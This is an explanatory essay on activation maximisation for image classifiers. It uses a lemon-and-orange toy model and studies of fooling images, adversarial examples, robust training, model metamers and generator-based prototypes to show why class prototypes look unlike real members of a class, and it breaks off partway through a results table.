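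Using $p(x\mid c)$ instead of $p(c\mid x)$ therefore solves only part of the problem. It restores the missing dimples, but searching for the most probable image still removes the individual quirks that every real lemon has.

Sampling would keep them. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* treats activation maximisation as a sampling method with the noise left out. For samples from the class, a step of the full method is approximately

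$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c)+\text{noise}$$

where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. With small steps and enough of them, this loop wanders among ordinary lemons, about 10 from the average in the 100-feature example. Without the noise, it climbs to the average lemon and stays there, whatever the starting point. Two random lemons would be about 14 apart, whereas two noiseless runs end in the same place. This explains why prototypes from different starting points can look so alike even when the class itself is varied.

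### What the most likely pictures look like

Experiments with models of $p(x)$ suggest that the problem also arises with images, not only with bell curves. In *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019) estimated densities from generative adversarial networks, which learn to turn random codes into realistic pictures. Among MNIST digits, the most likely images were all 1s, although 1s are about as frequent as other digits. Images of a 1 are simple and closely aligned, so they are concentrated in a small region of pixel space. The 1s were still the most likely when they were left out of training. Among CIFAR-10 photographs, the most likely had small objects on plain backgrounds. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 gave many MNIST digits a higher density than most of the photographs, though it would hardly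 ever generate anything like those digits.

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, towards high-density images. They got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the steering began. Ordinary sampling almost never produces such pictures, and the training data contained no cartoons. They also found that blurring an image raises its density, and that density estimates for one dataset had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image.

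These studies mostly concern images in general, but Falkiewicz and colleagues ranked real photographs within each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a generative model's estimates of $p(x\mid c)$ and $p(x)$. They then compared the top and bottom tenths using CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a piece of text. At $\omega=1$, where the ranking uses $p(x\mid c)$ alone, the top-ranked photographs looked much simpler than the bottom-ranked ones. As $\omega$ rose, this difference nearly disappeared on average. For "hammerhead shark", the highest-ranked photographs went from plain compositions to busier scenes with more of the class's distinguishing features. Individual classes changed in different directions, however, and they call the analysis exploratory. The average result shows that the preference for plain photographs no longer dominates at larger $\omega$, but not that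 a larger $\omega$ selects typical ones.

All of these densities are estimates and could be wrong, but quite different models all gave plain pictures higher densities. Krusinga and colleagues argue that even an exact density would be hard to interpret. They got more intuitive results by measuring density over the generator's codes instead of pixels. By this measure, the most likely CIFAR-10 images had a large, well-defined object, and the least likely included a car with its hood open.

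A change of measurement can move the most likely image because density depends on the units. Suppose we record the lemons' colour as $e^{x_1}$ instead of $x_1$. This stretches the yellow end of the scale and lowers the density there, so the most likely lemon moves from $x_1=1$ to $x_1=0$, the colour halfway to an orange. The fruits stay the same, and so does the classifier's probability for each one, because $p(c\mid x)$ does not depend on the units. So "the most likely image of the class" has no fixed meaning until we choose how to describe images, and neither pixels nor codes are obviously the correct choice.

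### How to read a missing or exaggerated feature

In the example, 99.9% of lemons have more dimples than the penalised prototype. Dimples don't help to separate lemons from oranges, so they don't affect the classifier's score, and the penalty removes them. The prototype's smoothness therefore doesn't mean that lemons are smooth, or that the classifier scores smooth lemons higher. More generally, a feature's absence from a prototype is no evidence that members of the class lack it.

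Which features disappear depends on the other classes. If buses are added as an equally common third class, with an average of (0, 0), dimples help to tell a lemon from a bus. The penalised prototype becomes about (2.1, 2.3) and regains most of its dimples, although the lemons haven't changed. An ImageNet classifier compares each class with 999 others, so a feature that lemons share only with oranges should remain in the lemon prototype. The features that may disappear are those that nearly all photographs have, such as coherent lighting or a horizon that runs right across the picture.

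We should expect a weak penalty to produce exaggeration, but the amount of exaggeration reveals little about the class. In the two-class example, reducing $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the yellowness from 1.96 to 2.92. Increasing $\lambda$ to 1 lowers the yellowness to 0.34, making the prototype less yellow than the average lemon. The classifier determines the direction of the change, but the amount depends heavily on $\lambda$, which the researcher picked.

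Top-scoring examples are exaggerated like the prototype, but they keep the features it lacks. Among 1,300 random lemons, the one with the highest score would have a yellowness of about 4.3, well above the prototype's. Its dimples would be ordinary, around 3, because selecting for colour doesn't affect them. A real top-scoring photograph can likewise be extreme in what separates its class from others, but it still includes the features the classifier ignores.

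### Where the example stops applying

The general argument also applies to a deep network, since maximising $p(c\mid x)$ alone still does not favour common images. But the numbers rely on simplifying assumptions that do not hold for real images.

In the example, the classifier's probabilities are exact everywhere, even for fruit that nobody has seen. A network learns from photographs, and training does little to constrain its scores on images far from them. The search can easily reach such images, and in practice it often ends in noise instead of an extra-yellow lemon. Bayes' rule alone doesn't fix this, because an error in the network's $p(c\mid x)$ carries over into the estimate of $p(x\mid c)$. A good model of $p(x)$ helps by keeping the search near real images, though one that is too strong can hide the classifier's faults.

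The penalty also pulls towards a different point. With photographs, it is usually centred on the overall average. For the lemons and oranges that average is (0, 3), so a penalty centred there would keep the dimples. But the average of many photographs is a blur, because nearly all of them contain sharp edges in different places and averaging blurs them. A penalty centred on this average therefore discourages sharp edges, even though nearly every photograph has them.

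Each fruit in the example has one peak, but real classes have several facets, and their average may be something that nobody photographs, such as a half-sliced lemon. Montavon and colleagues note that no single prototype can fully represent a class with several peaks. Activation maximisation can also combine facets, such as different poses. In the image model from *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning*, each class has a template for every pose, and the score measures how well an image matches these templates. The highest-scoring image is a sum of patches, each showing the pose that scores best in that patch.

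Finally, typical photographs are less uniform than bell curves suggest. With many independent features, nearly all samples from a bell curve have about the same log density per feature. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) reports log densities for 50,000 ImageNet test images at 64 by 64 pixels. Most fit a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with one long tail, but the greyscale photographs had much higher densities and formed a separate peak. A test based on the average log density may therefore reject an ordinary greyscale photograph of a lemon because its density is too high.

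## Why does unconstrained maximisation produce images unlike the class?

The lemon classifier gave the right probability for every possible fruit, so at worst its prototype was too yellow or too smooth. Maximising a class score in a deep network with no regulariser gives a much stranger image. *Feature Visualization* describes it as full of noise and "nonsensical high-frequency patterns", in which brightness or colour alternates between neighbouring pixels. Tuning the step size does not remove these patterns. With enough steps, some of what the unit really detects tends to appear too, but the noise still dominates.

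### Fooling images

The best-known demonstration is in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014). They had hoped to produce recognisable pictures. They used AlexNet, whose top prediction was correct for 57.4% of ImageNet validation images, and LeNet, a digit classifier with a 0.94% error rate on MNIST.

Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradient ascent. The algorithm stores the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored image for any class on which it scores higher. The algorithm uses only the network's probabilities, not its gradient.

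The experiments used two image encodings. In the direct encoding, each pixel starts at a random value and changes independently. In the indirect encoding, a small pattern-producing network computes each pixel's colour from its position, so a single change to the network can affect the whole picture, and the network easily produces symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website had already used this encoding to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, so it can produce images of objects.

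| Network | Images | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | evolved, either encoding, 200 generations | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | evolved, direct encoding, 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | evolved, indirect encoding, 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| AlexNet | validation photographs it labels correctly | 86.7% |
| AlexNet | validation photographs it labels wrongly | 33.7% |

Hardly any of the evolved images were recognisable without the label. The direct encoding mostly failed on ImageNet, but it still produced static-like images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. With the indirect encoding, the median confidence was about the same as for photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly, so confidence alone does not distinguish the evolved images from those photographs.

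Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on the class probability, starting from the average training image plus slight noise. This produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Adding a squared-norm penalty made the images more recognisable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. All these figures are for network designs from 1998 and 2012, not current classifiers.

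Many of the indirectly encoded images made some sense once a viewer knew the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons. Some images repeated the same element many times, and deleting copies often lowered the confidence a little. This fits the earlier argument that distinguishing features raise a class score whether or not the picture as a whole is common, but it doesn't explain why static should score 99%.

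### Three possible causes

One explanation is that the classifier relies on patterns that really do predict the class but that people do not see. The lemon example can include such a pattern. Keep the colour $x_1$, which averages 1 for lemons and −1 for oranges with a standard deviation of 1, and drop the dimples. Now add $x_3$, the strength of a faint checkerboard of light and dark pixels. It averages 0.02 for lemons and −0.02 for oranges, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Nobody would notice it, but it is the better clue, because its two averages lie four standard deviations apart instead of two. The log odds of "lemon" become

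$$2x_1+400x_3$$

Each gradient step now changes the checkerboard 200 times as much as the colour. An image halfway between yellow and orange, with a checkerboard of 0.05, has log odds of 20 for lemon, a probability of almost 1. The image looks nothing like a lemon, yet the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for this population of fruit. Zhu and Cangelosi cite evidence that networks can classify well from high-frequency features that people would not recognise.

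Another explanation is that training does little to constrain how the classifier responds to images unlike the training photographs. Suppose that a second faint pattern, $x_4$, has a strength of exactly 0 in every photograph. Training changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weight on $x_4$ keeps its random starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. Any value gives the same training loss, but a search over images will use whatever value is there to raise the score. Nguyen and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. In a high-dimensional space, the region that a classifier assigns to a class can be far larger than the part its photographs occupy. An image can therefore be deep inside the region and have a very high score, yet be far from every photograph.

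The remaining explanation is that the gradient has a checkerboard pattern. Convolutional networks shrink the image, either by skipping positions (strided convolution) or by summarising small blocks (pooling). When backpropagation carries the gradient back through these layers, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours. Hundreds of steps then build this pattern into the image. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the cause but adds that nobody fully understands why the high-frequency patterns form.

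### Which evidence separates the causes?

Gradient artefacts are not necessary to produce images that look nothing like the class but are classified with high confidence, because evolution produced such images without computing a gradient. The artefacts may well explain why gradient ascent produces fine-grained noise, and why it reached 99.99% confidence so easily when the direct encoding struggled.

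Comparing networks helps distinguish the other two causes. The checkerboard $x_3$ is useful for telling the fruits apart, so any well-trained classifier should learn about the same weight for it. The weight on $x_4$ depends on the random start, so it should differ between networks. Nguyen and colleagues evolved indirectly encoded images for one copy of AlexNet and showed them to another copy trained from different starting weights. The second copy assigned the same label to 64.4% of the images, against about 0.1% by chance, but only 6.1% reached 99% confidence in both. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, assigned matching labels to about a fifth of the images.

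Both causes therefore seem to contribute, with shared patterns pointing towards the class and quirks of the individual network producing much of the confidence. But the 64.4% figure overstates the evidence for shared *hidden* patterns, because the indirect encoding often draws features that people can also see, such as red stitching, and the two copies may have agreed because of those.

Retraining gave mixed results. When Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images to the ImageNet training set as a 1,001st class, the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website into the new class, so it had learned to detect the drawing style. This makes the drop weaker evidence that the original training was too undemanding. On MNIST, repeating the procedure through 14 retrained networks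 did not solve the problem, and the median confidence stayed above 97% in 12 of them.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually too little for people to notice, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The average lemon in the example has log odds of 10. Changing its checkerboard from 0.02 to −0.01 lowers the log odds to −2, so the classifier labels it an orange with a probability of 0.88, although the fruit is exactly as yellow as before. A search for an orange prototype that began at this lemon would make almost the same change in its first steps.

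Making an adversarial example and making an unconstrained prototype are thus much the same procedure, with a different starting image and a different stopping rule. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph until its activations in the last hidden layer nearly matched those of an unrelated photograph, yet it looked almost the same as before. When they maximised single units in that layer of a standard network, the results also often resembled the starting image. An unconstrained prototype may look like noise partly because it began as noise and needed little change to reach a high score.

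### Training a robust classifier

If the classifier's weights are the main problem, the same search should give better images on a classifier with better weights. Robust training is a way to test this. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over images $x$ and labels $y$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

Robust training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

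$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the pixels and $\varepsilon$ is its maximum length. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used $\varepsilon=3$ for ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, a change of this length shifts each value by about 2 brightness levels out of 255.

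1. Add a small random change to the photograph.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and take a step of length 0.5 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the total change is now longer than 3, scale it back to 3.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven such steps.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered photograph, keeping the original label.

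Steps 2 to 4 optimise the image as activation maximisation does, but to lower the correct class's score. The network therefore trains on the kind of image it would otherwise misclassify.

For a linear score with weights $w$, the worst change of length $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and no weight on $x_4$, the average lemon keeps a score of

$$w_1+0.02w_3-0.1\sqrt{w_1^2+w_3^2}$$

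With robust training, extra weight on the checkerboard stops helping when $w_3$ is about 0.2 times $w_1$. In the ordinary classifier, $w_3$ was 200 times $w_1$. Any weight on $x_4$ only increases the loss, so training removes it. Activation maximisation on the robust classifier produces a yellow fruit again, but accuracy on unaltered fruit falls from 98.7% to 84% because the checkerboard was informative. Robust training removes useful hidden patterns along with accidental ones, so we cannot tell from the better prototypes which kind had caused the noise.

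### Prototypes of robust classifiers

Santurkar and colleagues maximised class outputs of a robust ResNet-50 without a regulariser or a generator. They drew each starting image, a coloured blur, from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the class. They then took 60 steps to raise the label's log-probability, keeping the image within a distance of 40 from its start. Randomly selected results show recognisable objects at 224 by 224 pixels.

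The blurs already contain typical colours of the class and a rough layout, so some of the resemblance could come from them. But in another experiment, the search began from photographs of other classes and could move as far as 300, which is hardly a limit, and the results still resembled the target class. That classifier distinguished only nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

An image can be recognisable without being typical of its class. Santurkar and colleagues used two standard measures to compare ImageNet images made with a robust classifier with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The Inception Score is high when another classifier assigns the images confidently to many different classes. The robust classifier's images scored 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN's. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which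 other networks also classify confidently. The Fréchet Inception Distance is more relevant to typicality because it compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The robust classifier's images scored 36.0, against 7.4 for BigGAN's, so as a group they were much further from real photographs.

Engstrom and colleagues trained a standard and a robust ResNet-50, then used plain gradient ascent to maximise the activation of single units in the last hidden layer of each, starting from noise and from random photographs. The standard network gave mostly meaningless patterns. In the robust network, a unit gave the same recognisable feature from every starting image, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

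Both networks used the same strided convolutions, pooling and search, so these cannot be enough to cause the noise. Most of it comes from the weights that ordinary training produces. A lack of training on strange images is also not a full explanation, because robust training uses only photographs with very small changes, yet it improves searches that begin at pure noise. The faulty directions must therefore already be present close to the photographs. For example, the weight on $x_4$ has no effect on an unaltered photograph, where $x_4$ is 0, but it changes the score as soon as a slight alteration moves $x_4$ away from 0.

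Robust prototypes have two limitations. First, choosing which changes the network must ignore builds an assumption about human vision into the training, rather than into the search. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge this assumption when they call robustness a "prior". Second, robust training produces a different classifier. The ImageNet model of Santurkar and colleagues was only 45% accurate, less than AlexNet, and its prototypes are not evidence about what an ordinary ResNet-50 has learned.

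Robustness also doesn't guarantee that the classifier uses the object. Santurkar and colleagues trained one classifier to tell horses from zebras while limiting the change to each pixel value instead of the total change. Using this classifier to turn zebras into horses did not work properly, apparently because it associated "horse" with blue sky. Small pixel changes can't remove a sky, so robust training did not discourage the use of this spurious feature.

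*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) later put the same property to practical use by steering a diffusion model with the gradients of a robust classifier. It reports better pictures than with a standard classifier.

### Model metamers

Prototypes may look odd partly because their scores are extreme, and any recognition system might give odd results when pushed that far. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that this is not the whole explanation. A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activations as a real photograph at a chosen stage of a network, so its activations at that stage are ordinary.

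To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a photograph's activations $A$ at one stage. They then started from noise and changed the pixels over 24,000 steps to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

where $A'$ are the activations for the synthetic image. Later stages depend only on the matched one, so they match as well, including the class scores. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched better than those of random pairs of training images and the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

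The experiment used metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle, bottle and clock. Online participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise mask, and chose one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people classified 88.8% of natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

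For five standard ImageNet networks, people easily recognised metamers from early stages, because these looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones. The networks still classified these metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. Results were similar for five networks pretrained on larger datasets, four that learned without labels and two trained to rely less on texture.

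Metamers from all five robustly trained vision networks were significantly more recognisable than those from standard networks, but late-stage ones were still less recognisable than natural photographs. The test also overstates recognisability, because participants chose among 16 icons and a badly distorted image can still beat chance. Training with random changes of the same size did not give the same benefit. This makes sense in the linear case, where a random change to 150,528 values typically moves the score by about 1/388 as much as the worst change of that length.

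Among 25 robust networks, Feather and colleagues found that robustness and metamer recognisability had a rank correlation of only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Adversarial examples show that a network responds to differences people can't see, and robust training directly penalises this. It doesn't directly penalise the network for ignoring differences people can see, which is what unrecognisable metamers show. A fooling image resembles such a metamer because it gets the score of a real member of the class without looking like one.

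The same study offers a more direct test of the pooling explanation. Feather and colleagues modified AlexNet to smooth its activations before shrinking them, which reduces the artefacts of skipping positions. Metamers from the middle stages became much more recognisable, but those from the final stages hardly improved. They also compared this network with another modified AlexNet that was equally robust, and the smoothed one had more recognisable metamers. Pooling thus seems to account for part of the problem, and for little of it near the class outputs. (This is evidence about metamers, and class prototypes might behave differently.)

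Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, so much of what makes these images strange is peculiar to that network. Other networks recognised metamers from robust networks more often, and the metamers that networks recognised tended to be the ones that people recognised. These results are stronger evidence for quirks of individual networks, and weaker evidence for hidden patterns that all networks learn, than the fooling images of 2014 were.

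### Evidence from 2025

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. It also reports that matching a photograph's activations in several networks, switching between them every few steps, can produce natural-looking, recognisable images. One would expect this if quirks of individual networks cause much of the noise.

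However, combining networks did not solve this problem for class scores. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to maximise the average score of three networks, they still got at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Matching a whole layer of activations restricts an image much more than raising a single number does, which may explain the difference.

The evidence on prototypes is less direct for vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate them to one another. Zhu and Cangelosi maximised class logits in one transformer, ViT-B/16, and in three convolutional networks. The transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse, without clear outlines, although its "ladybug" still had red and black spots. But they optimised wave patterns instead of pixels and applied random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. These methods suppress high-frequency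 noise, so we can't tell from their images whether plain maximisation would give a transformer's prototype the same kind of noise.

The success of such methods shows that the result also depends on how the search is done. *Feature Visualization* explains that describing an image as a sum of waves instead of as pixels changes which peak of the score the search is likely to reach, without moving the peaks themselves. A standard network must therefore give high scores to some images that look more like the class, even though plain gradient ascent on pixels rarely finds them.

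*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) provides similar evidence for metamers. It compares ordinary metamers with images from a gradient-free search by having other networks classify both. For late layers of standard networks, the gradient-free images were much easier for the other networks to classify, even though they were further from the original photographs. The two methods have different objectives, so the absence of gradients may not be the reason. Still, the result suggests that metamers made by gradient descent make the images a standard network treats as equivalent to a photograph seem more alien than they are.

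## When a prototype looks realistic, how much of it comes from the classifier?

Most researchers who want a recognisable prototype keep the ordinary classifier and constrain the image instead. *Feature Visualization* ranks these constraints from weak to strong. With no constraint, the search produces adversarial noise. With the strongest, it can return only images from the dataset, so the result is a top-scoring example. Noise penalties, random shifts and learned models of real images lie in between.

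Stronger constraints make prototypes look more realistic, but they can also add things that merely appear alongside the class in photographs. If a prototype of "lawn mower" shows grass, a viewer can't tell from the picture alone whether the classifier responds to grass or the constraint added it because lawn mowers in photographs usually stand on grass.

### Constraints that know little about real images

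The simplest constraints penalise high-frequency noise. A common one is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A strip of five pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 4, while a strip with one edge, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, has a total variation of 1. A uniform strip has a total variation of 0, so the penalty also discourages the edges that objects need. Blurring the image at every step also weakens these edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves edges, reduces this problem slightly.

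The search applies random shifts, rotations and changes of size to the image before each step, so a pattern builds up only if it still raises the score after small movements. If a unit has weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 on four neighbouring pixels, a pattern that matches them scores 4. Moving the pattern one pixel along (and wrapping it round) reverses every sign and gives −4, so its average score over the two positions is 0. A broad yellow patch survives because it hardly changes when it moves by a pixel. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, mostly for hidden units.

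The same images used a Fourier parameterisation, which represents a picture as a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across it to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The method optimises these waves instead of the pixels. Photographs have most of their energy in the broad waves, so the method rescales the waves to give a typical step a similar balance. It also corrects for the way colours vary together in the training photographs. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps favouring them, and *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method is a regulariser or only speeds up the search.

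Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that this approach fails on newer networks. When they maximised the class logits of a vision transformer, the images had far more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. Their own method, MACO, makes this impossible. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs, $r$, and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

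$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. Fel and colleagues left the phases free because people recognise objects mainly by phase. They also add noise and crop the image at random during the search. The average magnitudes are not specific to any class, and they do not make an image realistic by themselves, because natural magnitudes with random phases give a cloudy texture.

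Fel and colleagues tested 500 class prototypes for each of three networks. Six other classifiers gave the intended label to 48% to 97% of the MACO images, depending on the pair of networks, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier method. The Fréchet Inception Distance improved less, for example from 250 to 231 for FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The researchers excluded methods that use learned models of images, because such models make prototypes more realistic by design.

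When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and noise from MACO, the average logit on FlexiViT rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images' distance from real images grew from 208 to 325. So the more realistic images had less than half the logit that the search could reach. Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network, and that showing a spurious feature may require an image with an unnatural spectrum.

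### Too weak or too strong

The search maximises $\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(x)$, which by Bayes' rule finds the most likely member of the class. Montavon and colleagues describe four cases for the constraint, in which the model of $p(x)$ is absent or very coarse, slightly underfitted to real images, well fitted, or overfitted to particular images.

We can reproduce these cases with the lemons and oranges if we give the classifier a fault. Suppose leaves are equally common beside both fruits, but the classifier treats them as evidence for lemons. Its log odds for a lemon are $2x_1+x_5$, where $x_1$ is yellowness and $x_5$ is the amount of leaf, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The average lemon has $x_1=1$ and $x_5=0$.

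| Model of $p(x)$ | Yellowness of the prototype | Excess of leaves |
|---|---|---|
| absent | no limit | no limit |
| underfitted ($\log p(x)$ multiplied by 0.01) | 2.2 | 0.62 |
| exact | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| overfitted (leaf variance of 0.01 instead of 1) | 1.0 | 0.001 |

The underfitted model makes the lemon too yellow, but the extra leaves are noticeable. With the exact model, the lemon looks right and the excess of leaf shrinks to a tenth of a standard deviation. The overfitted model, which might result from fitting to a few photographs with almost identical amounts of leaf, hides the excess completely. In the extreme case, the search essentially maximises $p(x)$ and the classifier hardly matters.

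Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend different models for different purposes. For finding faults in a classifier, a slightly underfitted model may be enough, such as one that only favours natural colours. For learning about a class that the classifier already gets right, they advise against an underfitted model, because the prototype may then lie far from the data and fail to represent the class. But a researcher often doesn't know in advance whether the classifier is right, so I would run the search with the constraint at several strengths and see which features fade as it gets stronger.

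Their experiment with MNIST digits shows how little the class score helps with this choice. They made prototypes for a three-layer classifier in three ways:

- a squared penalty on the distance from the average image of the digit;
- a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network that estimates $p(x)$;
- a generator with a two-layer decoder, and a penalty on the distance from the digit's average code.

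The classifier classified all the prototypes with full certainty, but only the second and third methods made sharp, realistic digits. Since the classifier and its certainty were the same in every case, the additional realism must come from the model of images. Even the first method used some information about the class, because it was given the average digit.

### Generator networks

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched over the codes of a generator network instead of pixels. The generator $g$ turns a list of numbers, the code $z$, into an image. With both networks fixed, the search looks for

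$$\max_z\; s_c(g(z))-\lambda\lVert z\rVert$$

The gradient runs back from the class score through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. Every image tried during the optimisation is one the generator can produce.

The generator was trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from codes, which were activations from the sixth layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Training rewarded images that matched the original in both pixels and the features of a comparison network, and that another network, trained to tell real images from synthetic ones, classified as real. During the search, Nguyen and colleagues used $\lambda=0.005$ and kept each code value within the range typical of real photographs. They chose $\lambda$, the step size and the number of steps by looking for the best images.

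The results were much more realistic than earlier prototypes. The "table lamp" image showed a single lamp with a shade and a base. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that CaffeNet captures an object's overall structure as well as its colours and textures. However, generators built on earlier layers of CaffeNet produced repeated fragments when used with the same classifier. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that each early-layer code value describes only a small area, so the search must coordinate many of them without any overall plan. If so, the coherent arrangement depends at least partly on the generator.

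Image quality also declined when they used the generator with GoogLeNet, and declined further with ResNet-50, although both classify ImageNet more accurately than CaffeNet. It probably declined because the generator was built from CaffeNet's features, rather than because the more accurate classifiers represent a table lamp less well. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that gradients may travel less well through deeper networks.

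Montavon and colleagues point out that the penalty on $z$ favours codes with a high probability, but these do not necessarily produce images with a high probability.

### Diffusion models

More recent methods replace the generator with a diffusion model, and some control it through text. *DEXTER* (2025) learns a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion produce a picture that strongly activates a chosen class output or hidden unit. Neither Stable Diffusion nor the classifier changes during the search. *Diffexplainer* (2024) also maximises class outputs with a diffusion model. It interprets the emphasis on legs in its "ostrich" image as a sign of what the classifier focuses on. That may be correct, but the diffusion model was trained on many pictures of ostriches and could have supplied the legs itself.

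The problem is more obvious in *DAM*, whose method makes 3D shapes. Its diffusion model needs the class label as an input, so with the label "car" it would tend to produce a car even without the classifier. In one test, the label and the classifier's target switched together between two classes at each step. This produced fusions such as a flat car body with wings, which *DAM* treats as supporting evidence of which features matter to each class output. But the diffusion model also received both labels, so the wings could have come from it instead of the classifier.

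Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to text prompts for another reason. Words can carry only part of the information in an image, so a prompt may be unable to express what activates a unit. They propose drawing samples directly from

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the activation and $\beta$ sets its influence. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to $p(x)$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With $\beta=0$ the samples are ordinary images, and with a large $\beta$ the activation dominates. If $s(x)$ is $\log p(c\mid x)$, the formula becomes $p(c\mid x)^{\beta}p(x)$, the weighted product that Falkiewicz and colleagues studied.

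This formula at least makes each part's contribution explicit. The method draws samples, so it can also keep ordinary variation. Zhou and colleagues tested it on internal features of DINOv3, a vision model, so there is no evidence yet on how it works for class outputs.

### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with a method that makes a synthetic image whose activations are similar to those of real images of a class. For a class output, it uses 50 randomly chosen training photographs of the class as references.

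VITAL compares activations one channel at a time. A channel is a set of units that look for the same feature at different positions in the image. Suppose a channel has four positions. In one reference photograph its activations are 0, 1, 5 and 2, and in another they are 3, 0, 0 and 1. VITAL sorts each list, giving 0, 1, 2, 5 and 0, 0, 1, 3, and averages them rank by rank to get 0, 0.5, 1.5, 4. If the synthetic image has activations 2, 6, 1 and 3 in that channel, its highest value, 6, should fall to 4, its second highest, 3, should fall to 1.5, and so on. The loss for a channel with $P$ positions is

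$$L=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\big(a_{(k)}-\bar a_{(k)}\big)^2$$

where $a_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest activation in the synthetic image and $\bar a_{(k)}$ is the average $k$-th highest activation in the references. In the example it is 2.375. VITAL adds up this loss over several layers, together with small penalties on noise, and changes the pixels to reduce the total.

This loss discourages repetition, because an image with twenty dog faces would have too many high activations in the channels that respond to faces. But the loss does not depend on where the activations occur, so an image can have a low loss even with its parts in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues report such failures, including an ambulance and a Persian cat with unrealistic structures.

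VITAL's loss for class outputs contains no class score, so the search does not optimise for one and the images are not class prototypes in the strict sense. They are more like model metamers, except that VITAL matches the average of many photographs and ignores position.

#### Results on ResNet-50 and other networks

Görgün and colleagues made three images per ImageNet class with each method. They checked whether the classifier under study gave each image its intended label, and whether CLIP, which had no part in making the images, chose the right class name. They also compared VITAL with DeepInversion, from *Dreaming to Distill* (2019), which uses a trained convolutional network to make training images for other networks. DeepInversion raises the class score while matching overall feature statistics, so it needs no photographs during the search. The results below are for ResNet-50.

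| Images | Classified as the target class | Recognised by CLIP | Right class in CLIP's top five | Fréchet distance |
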